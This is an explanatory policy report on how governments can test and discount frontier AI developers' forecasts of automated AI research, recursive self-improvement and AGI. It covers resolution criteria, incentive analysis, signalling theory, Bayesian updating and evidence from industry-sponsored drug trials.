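# How governments should weigh AI developers' claims that very powerful AI is imminent

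## What developers say is coming, and what governments must decide

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot. The best-known developers are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). During 2026, senior people at some of these companies said publicly that AI may do most of the work of building better AI soon, perhaps by 2028. The same companies want things from governments, and officials must decide how far to believe them and what to do in the meantime.

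### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People haven't agreed on which work counts or how well AI must do it, so two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may expect quite different systems. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

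An automated AI researcher is a narrower kind of system that can carry out AI research projects largely by itself, under human supervision. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that such a system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. AI research here means improving AI models, which involves deciding what to try, writing the code, running the experiments and interpreting the results.

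In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. People worry about how fast this loop could make AI advance. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues that because AI works much faster than people, research speeds up as AI does more of it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses Amdahl's law to discuss how much AI could speed up research. Under this rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the last tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already seen this effect, as human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it. Under full RSI no human step would remain, and Anthropic expects that the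 pace would then depend on the supply of computing power or on how quickly AI finds more efficient methods.

Developers use the term RSI in different ways. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others mean AI that does the whole job alone. Only the second sense would change what a government has to do. OpenAI has used the term both ways. In June, its proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), said there were "early signs" of RSI because AI was speeding up AI development. In September, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that such acceleration is not RSI, only evidence of where things are heading. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University,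 points out that RSI in the loose sense has gone on for years, because people use each generation of models to help write the code for the next.

### What developers were saying by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported strong progress toward the company's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about fifteen months away as of December 2026. By its own measurements, OpenAI had already reached an earlier goal, a "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks under human direction. It also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and Lehane added three days later that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today. OpenAI had been less specific about what such systems would achieve. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident"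 of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, but allowed that it could be wrong.

Anthropic as a company gives no year. The timeline in *When AI builds itself* ends with a stage called "Closing the loop", dated "20XX?". The company says recursive self-improvement (RSI) is not here and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction, or AI runs the whole development process. It thinks a stall is unlikely and the world is probably heading into the second, with full RSI plausible after that.

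Its leaders go further when they speak for themselves. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so "not inevitable" and "above 60%" come from the same person. The two statements are consistent, since his forecast leaves a chance of up to 40% that this doesn't happen by then, but a minister who hears only one will get a very different impression from a minister who hears only the other. Amodei forecasts that powerful AI is likely if capability keeps rising with computing power for "only a year or two longer".

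The AI researcher that OpenAI forecasts would work under human supervision, whereas Clark forecasts a system that someone could tell to make a better version of itself and then leave alone. Describing both as "AGI by 2028" would hide the difference that matters most for safety.

Musk said in March 2026 that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company improved its Grok models, but he gave no timeline.

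The evidence from Google DeepMind in these months consists of endorsements. Anca Dragan, its head of AI safety and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), signed a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Then on 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in favour of safety. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, publicly agreed the same day, as did Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the whole shift took nine hours. Such endorsements give officials less information about timing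 than Clark's number does, because someone can want a slower pace without having a particular date in mind.

The four companies are all American competitors, and their agreement falls well short of a consensus of the field. It does not show what DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer expects, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

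Opinion outside the companies is more mixed. Thickstun says attempts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems have so far brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a growing number of researchers consider language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, a dead end and want new designs. It also reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had found progress surprisingly slow, though he promised big leaps ahead.

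Anthropic itself describes fairly specifically how progress could slow. The rapid gains of recent years may level off. More computing power and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case further progress would have to wait for a new idea. Chip factories and electricity grids may not expand fast enough, or a sudden shock may cut the supply of chips or power. Any of these could make even a sincere forecast wrong.

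### What developers ask of governments

Developers who make these forecasts also have requests for governments. OpenAI set out most of its requests in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Amodei published his in the same month.

| Request | What the developers propose | What a developer could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | OpenAI: a federal body tests the most capable models before release but cannot block them. Amodei: qualified outsiders test them, and the government can block release | Public trust in its products, and a hurdle for newcomers at the frontier |
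| One national rulebook | OpenAI: a federal law overrides state laws on the same risks | One set of duties in place of many |
| Export rules | OpenAI and Amodei: tighter controls on advanced chips | Foreign rivals with less computing power |
| Money, chips and energy | OpenAI: the United States invests in computing power, energy and infrastructure | Cheaper or more plentiful inputs |
| Government purchasing | OpenAI: agencies stop using frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation | Fewer competitors for public contracts |
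| Competition law | OpenAI: legal certainty for developers that cooperate on safety | Freedom to deal with rivals on matters that the law now makes risky |

OpenAI and Amodei both propose mandatory testing, but the laws they want are quite different. Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Amodei wants rules closer to US aircraft regulation, with a power to block or reverse a release, but only for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

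Some developers' proposals would cost their own companies money. Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could help fund income support if AI permanently destroys jobs, and he thinks AI companies should cover the electricity price rises their data centres cause. Lehane wants federal safety rules to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, including OpenAI, but not to startups. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring fresh accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing.

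Competition law is the clearest example of why believing developers' claims has drawbacks. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and on 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the previous weekend's statements, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would reduce what customers get for their money. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. A writer in Lawfare is more sympathetic, arguing that legal uncertainty discourages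 laboratories from working together on safety and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly.

Which view is right depends a good deal on the timeline. An agreed pause may be one of the most useful things a government could permit if RSI is two years away, but if it is thirty years away, the same exemption would let the largest sellers in a market restrain competition for very little benefit. The other requests also depend on the timeline, some more than others. Testing models for cyberattack skills makes sense given what they can already do, while the case for a large public investment in computing power depends much more on the forecast.

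### The official's difficulty

The people who know most about unreleased AI systems work for the companies that build them. OpenAI concedes that policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress toward RSI. Because developers also have a stake in the matter, officials can neither take their claims at face value nor dismiss them. Writing about Clark's forecast, Axios called Anthropic's announcement "a positioning play" but added that this did not make the company's admission about RSI any less real.

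Waiting for certainty is itself a decision with consequences. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is fifteen months away. A government that waits until such a system demonstrably exists will write its first rules after it arrives.

Acting too early can also do harm, as Amodei explains well. He defends Anthropic's earlier preference for disclosure rules over binding ones by arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. Laws written then could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up nearly all of the effort. A statute is much harder to revise than a company policy, especially once the statute suits the firms it covers. Amodei now believes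 the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and Lehane writes that the greater danger lies in waiting too long. They may be right, but governments need to check developers' claims of urgency along with their other claims.

A sensible way to check a developer's claim is to start by restating it so that someone could later tell whether it came true. The official then allows for what the speaker stands to gain and looks at how earlier forecasts turned out. Next, the official examines the evidence about present systems, starting with the figures companies publish about their own research, then considers tests by outsiders, and then seeks whatever the companies have not published. Some doubt will remain, so the official finally compares the consequences of reacting too much with those of reacting too little, and chooses measures in stages, each triggered by an agreed event.

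## Restating a claim so that it can be checked

A developer's announcement that very powerful AI is imminent usually makes several claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for the others. An official should therefore start by separating the claims. Each forecast then needs a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

### Five kinds of claim

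OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is a good text to practise on because it contains all five kinds of claim that an official is likely to meet. Most of its claims are about coding agents, programs in which an AI model writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision.

| Kind of claim | OpenAI's version | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about today's models | Its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks | Tests of the same models by outsiders |
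| A fact about the company's own work | Since June 2026 its agents have run for more hours in total than its researchers have worked | Company records that an auditor can inspect |
| A dated forecast | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A resolution criterion written now and applied on the date |
| A causal claim | Agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research progress | A comparison with similar research done without them |
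| A request for policy | The law should make companies publicly track their progress toward RSI | A weighing of costs and benefits, both if the forecast is right and if it is wrong |

OpenAI calls March 2028 a goal, which commits it to less than a forecast would. When Sam Altman announced the date in October 2025, he added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (post reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). An official who wants a forecast has to ask for one, preferably as a probability.

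Causal claims are the hardest to check. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, and that the rise coincided with heavier use of agents. But its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so nobody can tell from the count how much the agents contributed. More experiments also may not bring proportionally faster progress, because other steps in research can remain bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law describes. OpenAI accepts both points. A developer that wanted to measure the effect could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without its newest agents and compare how long the projects took.

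A proposed policy may be worthwhile even if the forecast used to support it is wrong. For example, public tracking of recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be useful even if the automated AI researcher arrived five years later than forecast, because it would show the delay.

### Matching a claim to a test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), offers policymakers a method for checking claims about what today's models can do. The method is built on three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and why should anyone think that the test supports the claim?

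Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, and some developers have presented high scores as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. They find that a high score mostly supports the narrower claim that the model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. A claim about other sciences would need more evidence, and a claim about reasoning in general goes well beyond what the questions can show. Nobody can measure reasoning directly, as they can measure accuracy at arithmetic, so a company that says its model can reason has to explain why its test measures reasoning.

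The brief divides the third question into five kinds of validity. The examples below apply them to the claim that an AI system can do AI research.

| Validity | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover everything relevant? | All the tasks involve coding, and none involves deciding which experiment to run |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with a measure that people already trust? | The system scores well, but experienced researchers rate its work poorly |
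| Construct | Does the test measure the ability it is meant to measure? | The system scores well because it saw the answers during training |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | The system works well with its developer's own tools and fails in a university laboratory |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | A ministry reads a high score as proof that AI can replace scientists, and cuts research posts |

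The authors also want developers to state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone deploys a system in a critical area such as healthcare. Governments could reasonably ask the same of a company that cites its own tests to support a timeline.

The method fits timeline claims less well, however, because it compares a claim with a test that somebody has already run, and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. For a forecast, the official has to agree on the test in advance.

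### The research intern

OpenAI did not do this for the automated research intern it had promised by September 2026. That month it announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined the intern as able to handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person "a few days".

Earlier descriptions of the intern differed. Altman's original post said it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but did not say what it would be able to do. In March 2026, Heaven (2026), in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described a system that could take on a few specific research problems by itself. The Decoder quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on delegating tasks that would take a person a few days. An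 interviewer then asked Pachocki how he would know that OpenAI had reached the goal. According to The Transcript Desk, in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he named how long the system can work on its own and how specific its task has to be, but set no level for either. In July, another OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, instead compared the company's GPT-5.6 model with a human research intern, telling The Information that he would choose the model for most tasks.

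Pachocki's examples in the interview had a person giving the system a specific idea to try, which broadly fits "under human direction". It would therefore be unfair to say that OpenAI simply lowered its standard. But anyone who relied on the magazine's "by itself" in March would have expected more than OpenAI claimed in September.

The final definition is also loose, because a task can count as "well-defined" whether a person has done a little or a lot of the work before the system starts. Turning a vague problem into a precise task is a large part of research, and an agent given a two-page plan has an easier job than one given a sentence. Researchers who choose which tasks to delegate will also tend to pick those they expect the agent to manage.

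"Under human direction" could mean one instruction at the start of the week or a correction every hour. OpenAI found that humans intervened at least once in over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours.

The definition allows people to help and sets no success rate for tasks of a few days, so a system that completed one such task in twenty would arguably qualify. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble* that in November OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That figure is therefore compatible with the September announcement.

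OpenAI alone set the goal, worded the definition, chose the measurements, and judged and announced the result. It used another AI system to classify whether its agents had succeeded at a task, and it left uncertain cases out of its success rates. It never said what result would have counted as missing the goal. To its credit, it described its methods and called its measurements preliminary, which companies don't have to do.

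An outsider would have needed a resolution criterion along these lines, agreed when Altman announced the goal:

> By 30 September 2026, an evaluator whom OpenAI does not pay draws 40 tasks at random from the work that OpenAI's researchers have planned. Researchers who did not build the system estimate that each task would take a skilled person two to five working days. The system receives the same written instructions as a human intern, and a person may spend up to 30 minutes per task answering its questions. Reviewers grade its work alongside work by human interns, without knowing which is which. OpenAI has met the goal if, on at least 20 of the 40 tasks, the reviewers judge the system's work good enough to use. If nobody runs the test, the goal counts as unverified.

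People could argue about every number in this test. A government that worries mainly about safety might want to know when the system succeeds on ten tasks, and an employer when it succeeds on thirty-five. But they would have had that argument before the result came in. Judging by the 46% figure for much shorter tasks, OpenAI would probably have failed a version with no human help. It's hard to say whether it would have passed with 30 minutes of help per task.

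### The automated AI researcher

The goal for March 2028 is vaguer still. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would build a true automated AI researcher and "define what that means". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean AI that conducts original research from start to finish. The Decoder described a group of agents that would work independently on complex problems in fields including mathematics and physics. By September 2026 OpenAI was describing a system that works "under human supervision" on alignment and on deep learning, the technique behind today's models.

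A system that greatly improved AI models but contributed nothing to physics would satisfy the September description but not The Decoder's. "Supervision" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that people watch the system and can stop it, or that they approve each experiment before it runs. OpenAI doesn't explain how supervising the researcher differs from directing the intern. If the two are much the same, the researcher may be little more than an intern with longer tasks.

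Pachocki's interview offers a better dividing line. He did not expect that anyone in 2026 would be able to tell a system "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment" and have it do so. An intern needs a specific idea from someone else, whereas a researcher can start from a broad goal. A ministry could build on that distinction and adopt this criterion now:

> By 31 March 2028, a frontier developer has a system that can do AI research starting from a broad goal. An independent evaluator sets ten one-sentence goals that the developer has not seen, such as "train a model of this quality with half the computing power". The system has four weeks and a fixed amount of computing power for each goal. It chooses, runs and interprets its own experiments. People may watch it and stop it for safety reasons, but may not suggest ideas, repair its code or select its results. Teams of three experienced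 researchers pursue the same goals with the same time and computing power, using only AI tools released before 2027. Outside reviewers compare the results without knowing who produced them. The developer has met the criterion if the system matches or beats the human team on at least five goals. If the developer refuses access, the ministry records the claim as unverified.

This test would be expensive, and a ministry may have no legal power to demand the access it needs. A cheaper version could use three goals. Another could rely on the developer's logs of who proposed each experiment in its own research, but the evaluator would have to trust those logs.

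The ministry should publish the score as well as the verdict. A system that matched the human team on four goals out of ten would fail, but it could still speed up or otherwise change AI research considerably. A minister who heard only "not met" might wrongly conclude that there was no cause for concern. Jack Clark's forecast for the end of 2028 would need a separate criterion, because a system could pass this test and still be unable to train its own successor without human help.

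### The trouble with "AGI"

Such a criterion is much harder to write for AGI, because people use the term for very different things. OpenAI's definition, as quoted in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), is "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) collects several others. Dario Amodei has described something smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has suggested any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, went through about half a dozen definitions in one conversation and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this could include a calculator.

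According to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Profit depends on prices and costs as well as on what a system can do, so a fairly limited product could reach that figure by selling well, and a far more capable system might never reach it if its developer kept it for internal use.

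AGI has so many meanings that a company can declare it whenever it likes, or put it off by pointing to something AI still does badly. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

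Specialists in Australia disputed Greg Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), but he had given them no test that could prove him wrong. Governments also had no rule that depended on whether he was right. The American review of GPT-6 Astra was voluntary, and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Three days later, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and that its automated AI researcher was due in 2028. A minister who had promised to act "when AGI arrives" could not have told whether it had.

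Critics think the term does more harm than this. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise that large can justify almost any investment or environmental damage today. The institute says it also gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems do. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the United States spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. The initiative was meant to produce general advances in AI, but it did not meet its own goals. Salvaggio adds that when nobody has specified the goal, a company can present almost any new product as progress towards it. He advises policymakers to demand specifics.

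That advice is sound, but some of the critics' evidence is vague in the same way. Both rely on a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in early 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method and did not mention a date. A researcher could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect a new idea to bring AGI within a few years, so the survey doesn't establish the claim in Salvaggio's title. The respondents may also have understood "AGI" differently. And the survey is old for this field. Fried reports that by September 2026 Astra had helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers.

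Defenders of the term can reply that an imprecise word may still refer to a real change. Nobody can name the day a child becomes an adult, but the difference matters, so the law sets an age. The Turing test, which asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, is similar. OpenAI observes that people had talked about this milestone for decades, and that when computers passed the popular version of it, daily life went on mostly as before. Computers had learned to converse, even though few people could have said exactly when. But a government would have learned little about what to do next from knowing that a machine had passed.

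Officials can treat talk of AGI as a reason to ask, for example, which tasks the system can do, how reliably, at what cost and with how much human help. But they should keep the term out of statutes, which need a measurable threshold. They should be just as careful with RSI. When OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote of RSI, "I think it's their new AGI", and noted that the company hadn't spelled out the abbreviation. A law requiring companies to track their progress toward RSI, as OpenAI proposes, would have to define what they must measure.

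## Allowing for what the speaker stands to gain

A resolution criterion settles a forecast only when the forecast's date arrives. Until then, officials have to decide how much to trust the developer's forecast, which depends partly on what the developer gains if people believe it. Developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how soon very powerful AI will come.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

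| Audience | Why a developer might overstate how near or how powerful AI is | Why it might understate |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Expected growth supports a higher share price | Talk of disaster or strict regulation makes the shares look riskier |
| Recruits | Able people want to work on the most important project | Some people won't join a company they consider reckless |
| Customers | A stronger product justifies a higher price | Businesses avoid systems that they expect to misbehave |
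| Legislators | Urgency helps to win public money and rules that rivals find harder to meet | Urgency invites licences, bans and taxes |
| Courts | Hardly any reason | A company that admitted it knew of a danger is easier to sue |

Anthropic had to address nearly all of these audiences at once in autumn 2026, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The sale raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). In October, before the shares began trading, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Dario Amodei that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. Buyers at that price are paying mostly for future growth, so the seller gains a great deal if they believe AI will soon be far more powerful.

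In a letter, Bernie Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan, 2026, *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei*). The two messages are less contradictory than he thought, because a sufficiently powerful technology could be both very profitable and very dangerous. But his letter also put pressure on Amodei to understate the danger. Moreno called his comments "panic-inducing" and wanted him to talk about national security instead. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a share offering, that US government action was a risk to the business, so its chief executive has good reason to sound calmer.

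A company can also sound alarmed to one audience and confident to another. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said publicly in September that the company had no plan yet. In November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei published an essay saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Both may be right, since a risk can be reducible before anyone knows how to reduce it. Officials should still collect what a company tells each audience and ask it to explain the differences.

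A warning that seems bad for business can still benefit the company that gives it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew it for some responsible practice, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. Critics suspect other benefits. In *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, Wilcox (2026) accuses Anthropic of amplifying fear to rig the industry's rules in its favour. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve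 the companies it covers.

Almost anything a developer says will therefore serve one of its interests. Economists have worked out when an audience can still learn from such a speaker.

### What words, costly acts and silence can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), modelled an adviser who knows something a decision-maker does not, and who wants a somewhat different decision. They found that cheap talk can still convey information, but only roughly, and that it conveys less the more the two sides' interests differ.

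Suppose the true urgency of AI lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. The official wants to react at the right level, and the developer always wants a reaction one point stronger. If the developer named an exact number, the official would expect some exaggeration and subtract it. The developer would then exaggerate more, and soon the official could learn nothing from the numbers.

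The developer can credibly say that the urgency is "low", meaning below 3, or "high", meaning between 3 and 10. The official responds with the middle of the range, which is 1.5 for "low" and 6.5 for "high". A developer that knows the urgency is 2 wants a reaction of 3. Since 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, it does best by truthfully saying "low". In this example, the developer can't credibly be more precise than that. If it wanted a reaction 2.5 points too strong, instead of 1, the official could learn nothing from what it said.

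The result depends on the speaker risking nothing by making the statement, on nobody being able to check it, and on the official knowing which way the speaker leans. Developers' forecasts don't always meet these conditions. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, so a company risks more by what it tells investors there than by what it says in an interview. It also risks more once an official writes down how the forecast will be judged, because its reputation will suffer if the forecast turns out to be wrong. The way a developer leans is harder to establish, since it may want more alarm when it seeks export controls and less when a legislature is considering licences.

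A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what it conveys. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how such signals work, using education as his example. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs the less able workers 1 and the more able workers only 0.5, because they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. The more able workers study because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while the less able don't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer can then tell them apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

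This works because the costs differ. If a year and a half of education cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. The same reasoning applies to developers' enormous spending on data centres, because a company that expected only steady growth in demand for chatbots might build many of the same ones. The spending is good evidence that the company expects customers, but much weaker evidence that it expects AI to take over AI research by 2028.

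Silence can also be informative. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can prove how good their product is but may choose to say nothing. Suppose that products score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. Buyers who hear nothing might assume a score of 50. Every seller with a higher score then has a reason to reveal it, so the silent sellers are those below 50, and buyers lower their guess to 25. Sellers above 25 then reveal their scores too. This continues until every seller except the worst has something to gain by revealing its score, and buyers treat silence as very bad news.

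This happens only if buyers know that the seller has the information. If they think there is a 50% chance that the seller never tested the product, the seller may be silent because it has nothing to disclose, and the process stops early. With the same range of scores, any seller with a score below about 41 can keep quiet, because buyers will assume a score of about 41. Proof must also be cheap for the seller to provide, and buyers must know what the seller wants them to believe.

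Officials often can't tell what an AI developer's silence about a result means, because the developer might hide a poor result on automated research from investors and a very good one from regulators. They also may not know whether the developer has a result at all, but they can ask it in writing whether it has measured a particular thing, such as how often its agents finish a week-long research task. If the company says yes but won't give the result, its silence is much more informative than it was before. Some governments may prefer to make disclosure compulsory.

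### How far a claim should move an official

An official can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a developer's claim should change their mind. The calculation requires three estimates: how probable the official thought the claim was before hearing it (the prior), how likely the developer would be to make the claim if it were true, and how likely the developer would be to make it if it were false.

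> Probability that the claim is true, given that the developer makes it = (prior × chance of making it if true) ÷ (prior × chance of making it if true + (1 − prior) × chance of making it if false)

Suppose, for illustration, that the official thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true before hearing the developer make it. Suppose also that the developer, which has a lot to gain, would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. In 100 such cases, the claim would be true in 20, and the developer would make it in 19 of those. It would be false in the other 80, and the developer would make it in 56 of those. The official would therefore hear the claim in 75 cases, and it would be true in 19 of them, or about 25%.

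The likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.95 divided by 0.70, or about 1.4. If the official instead had a statement that was three times as likely to be made if the claim were true than if it were false, perhaps because the speaker had less to gain by making it up, the same prior of 20% would rise to about 43%.

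A developer's interest in the outcome therefore weakens its claim as evidence but doesn't make the claim false. If the developer would say the same thing whatever the facts, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the official should stay at 20%. Going below 20%, as many people would on hearing a self-serving claim, would be right only if developers made the claim more often when it was false than when it was true. The official should also check the developer's data and arguments separately, because their quality doesn't depend on who supplied them.

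The rule also implies that developers' statements deserve most attention when they go against the company's interest. If the developer in the example did not make the claim, the official's estimate should fall from 20% to 4%, because companies with so much to gain from such a claim usually make it. So when OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in September that recursive self-improvement (RSI) was not happening, he gave officials more information than another announcement of rapid progress would have, at least if the company's main temptation is to exaggerate. If the company is more worried about regulation, his denial is less informative.

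If four developers make the claim, the second, third and fourth add much less evidence than the first, because whatever led one of them to make it wrongly would probably affect the others too. The four companies sell similar products and raise money from similar investors, and their staff read the same papers. An official who treated each claim as independent evidence would raise the estimate from 20% to about 46%, which is too high.

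### How much interest distorts: evidence from drug trials

The 70% in that example is a guess, and an official might reasonably want something firmer. The best-measured parallel is in medicine, where manufacturers pay for many studies of their own products. Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared such studies with others in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. They gathered 75 papers, each examining a set of drug or medical device studies.

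| What they compared | Sponsored studies relative to the rest | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

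A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would too. The result on harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference.

Lundh and colleagues also found that sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual signs of a badly run study. They were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But a sponsor can influence a result in ways these checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The lower agreement between sponsored studies' results and conclusions suggests that some of the distortion enters during the write-up, so an official reading a developer's report should spend more time on the measurements than on the summary.

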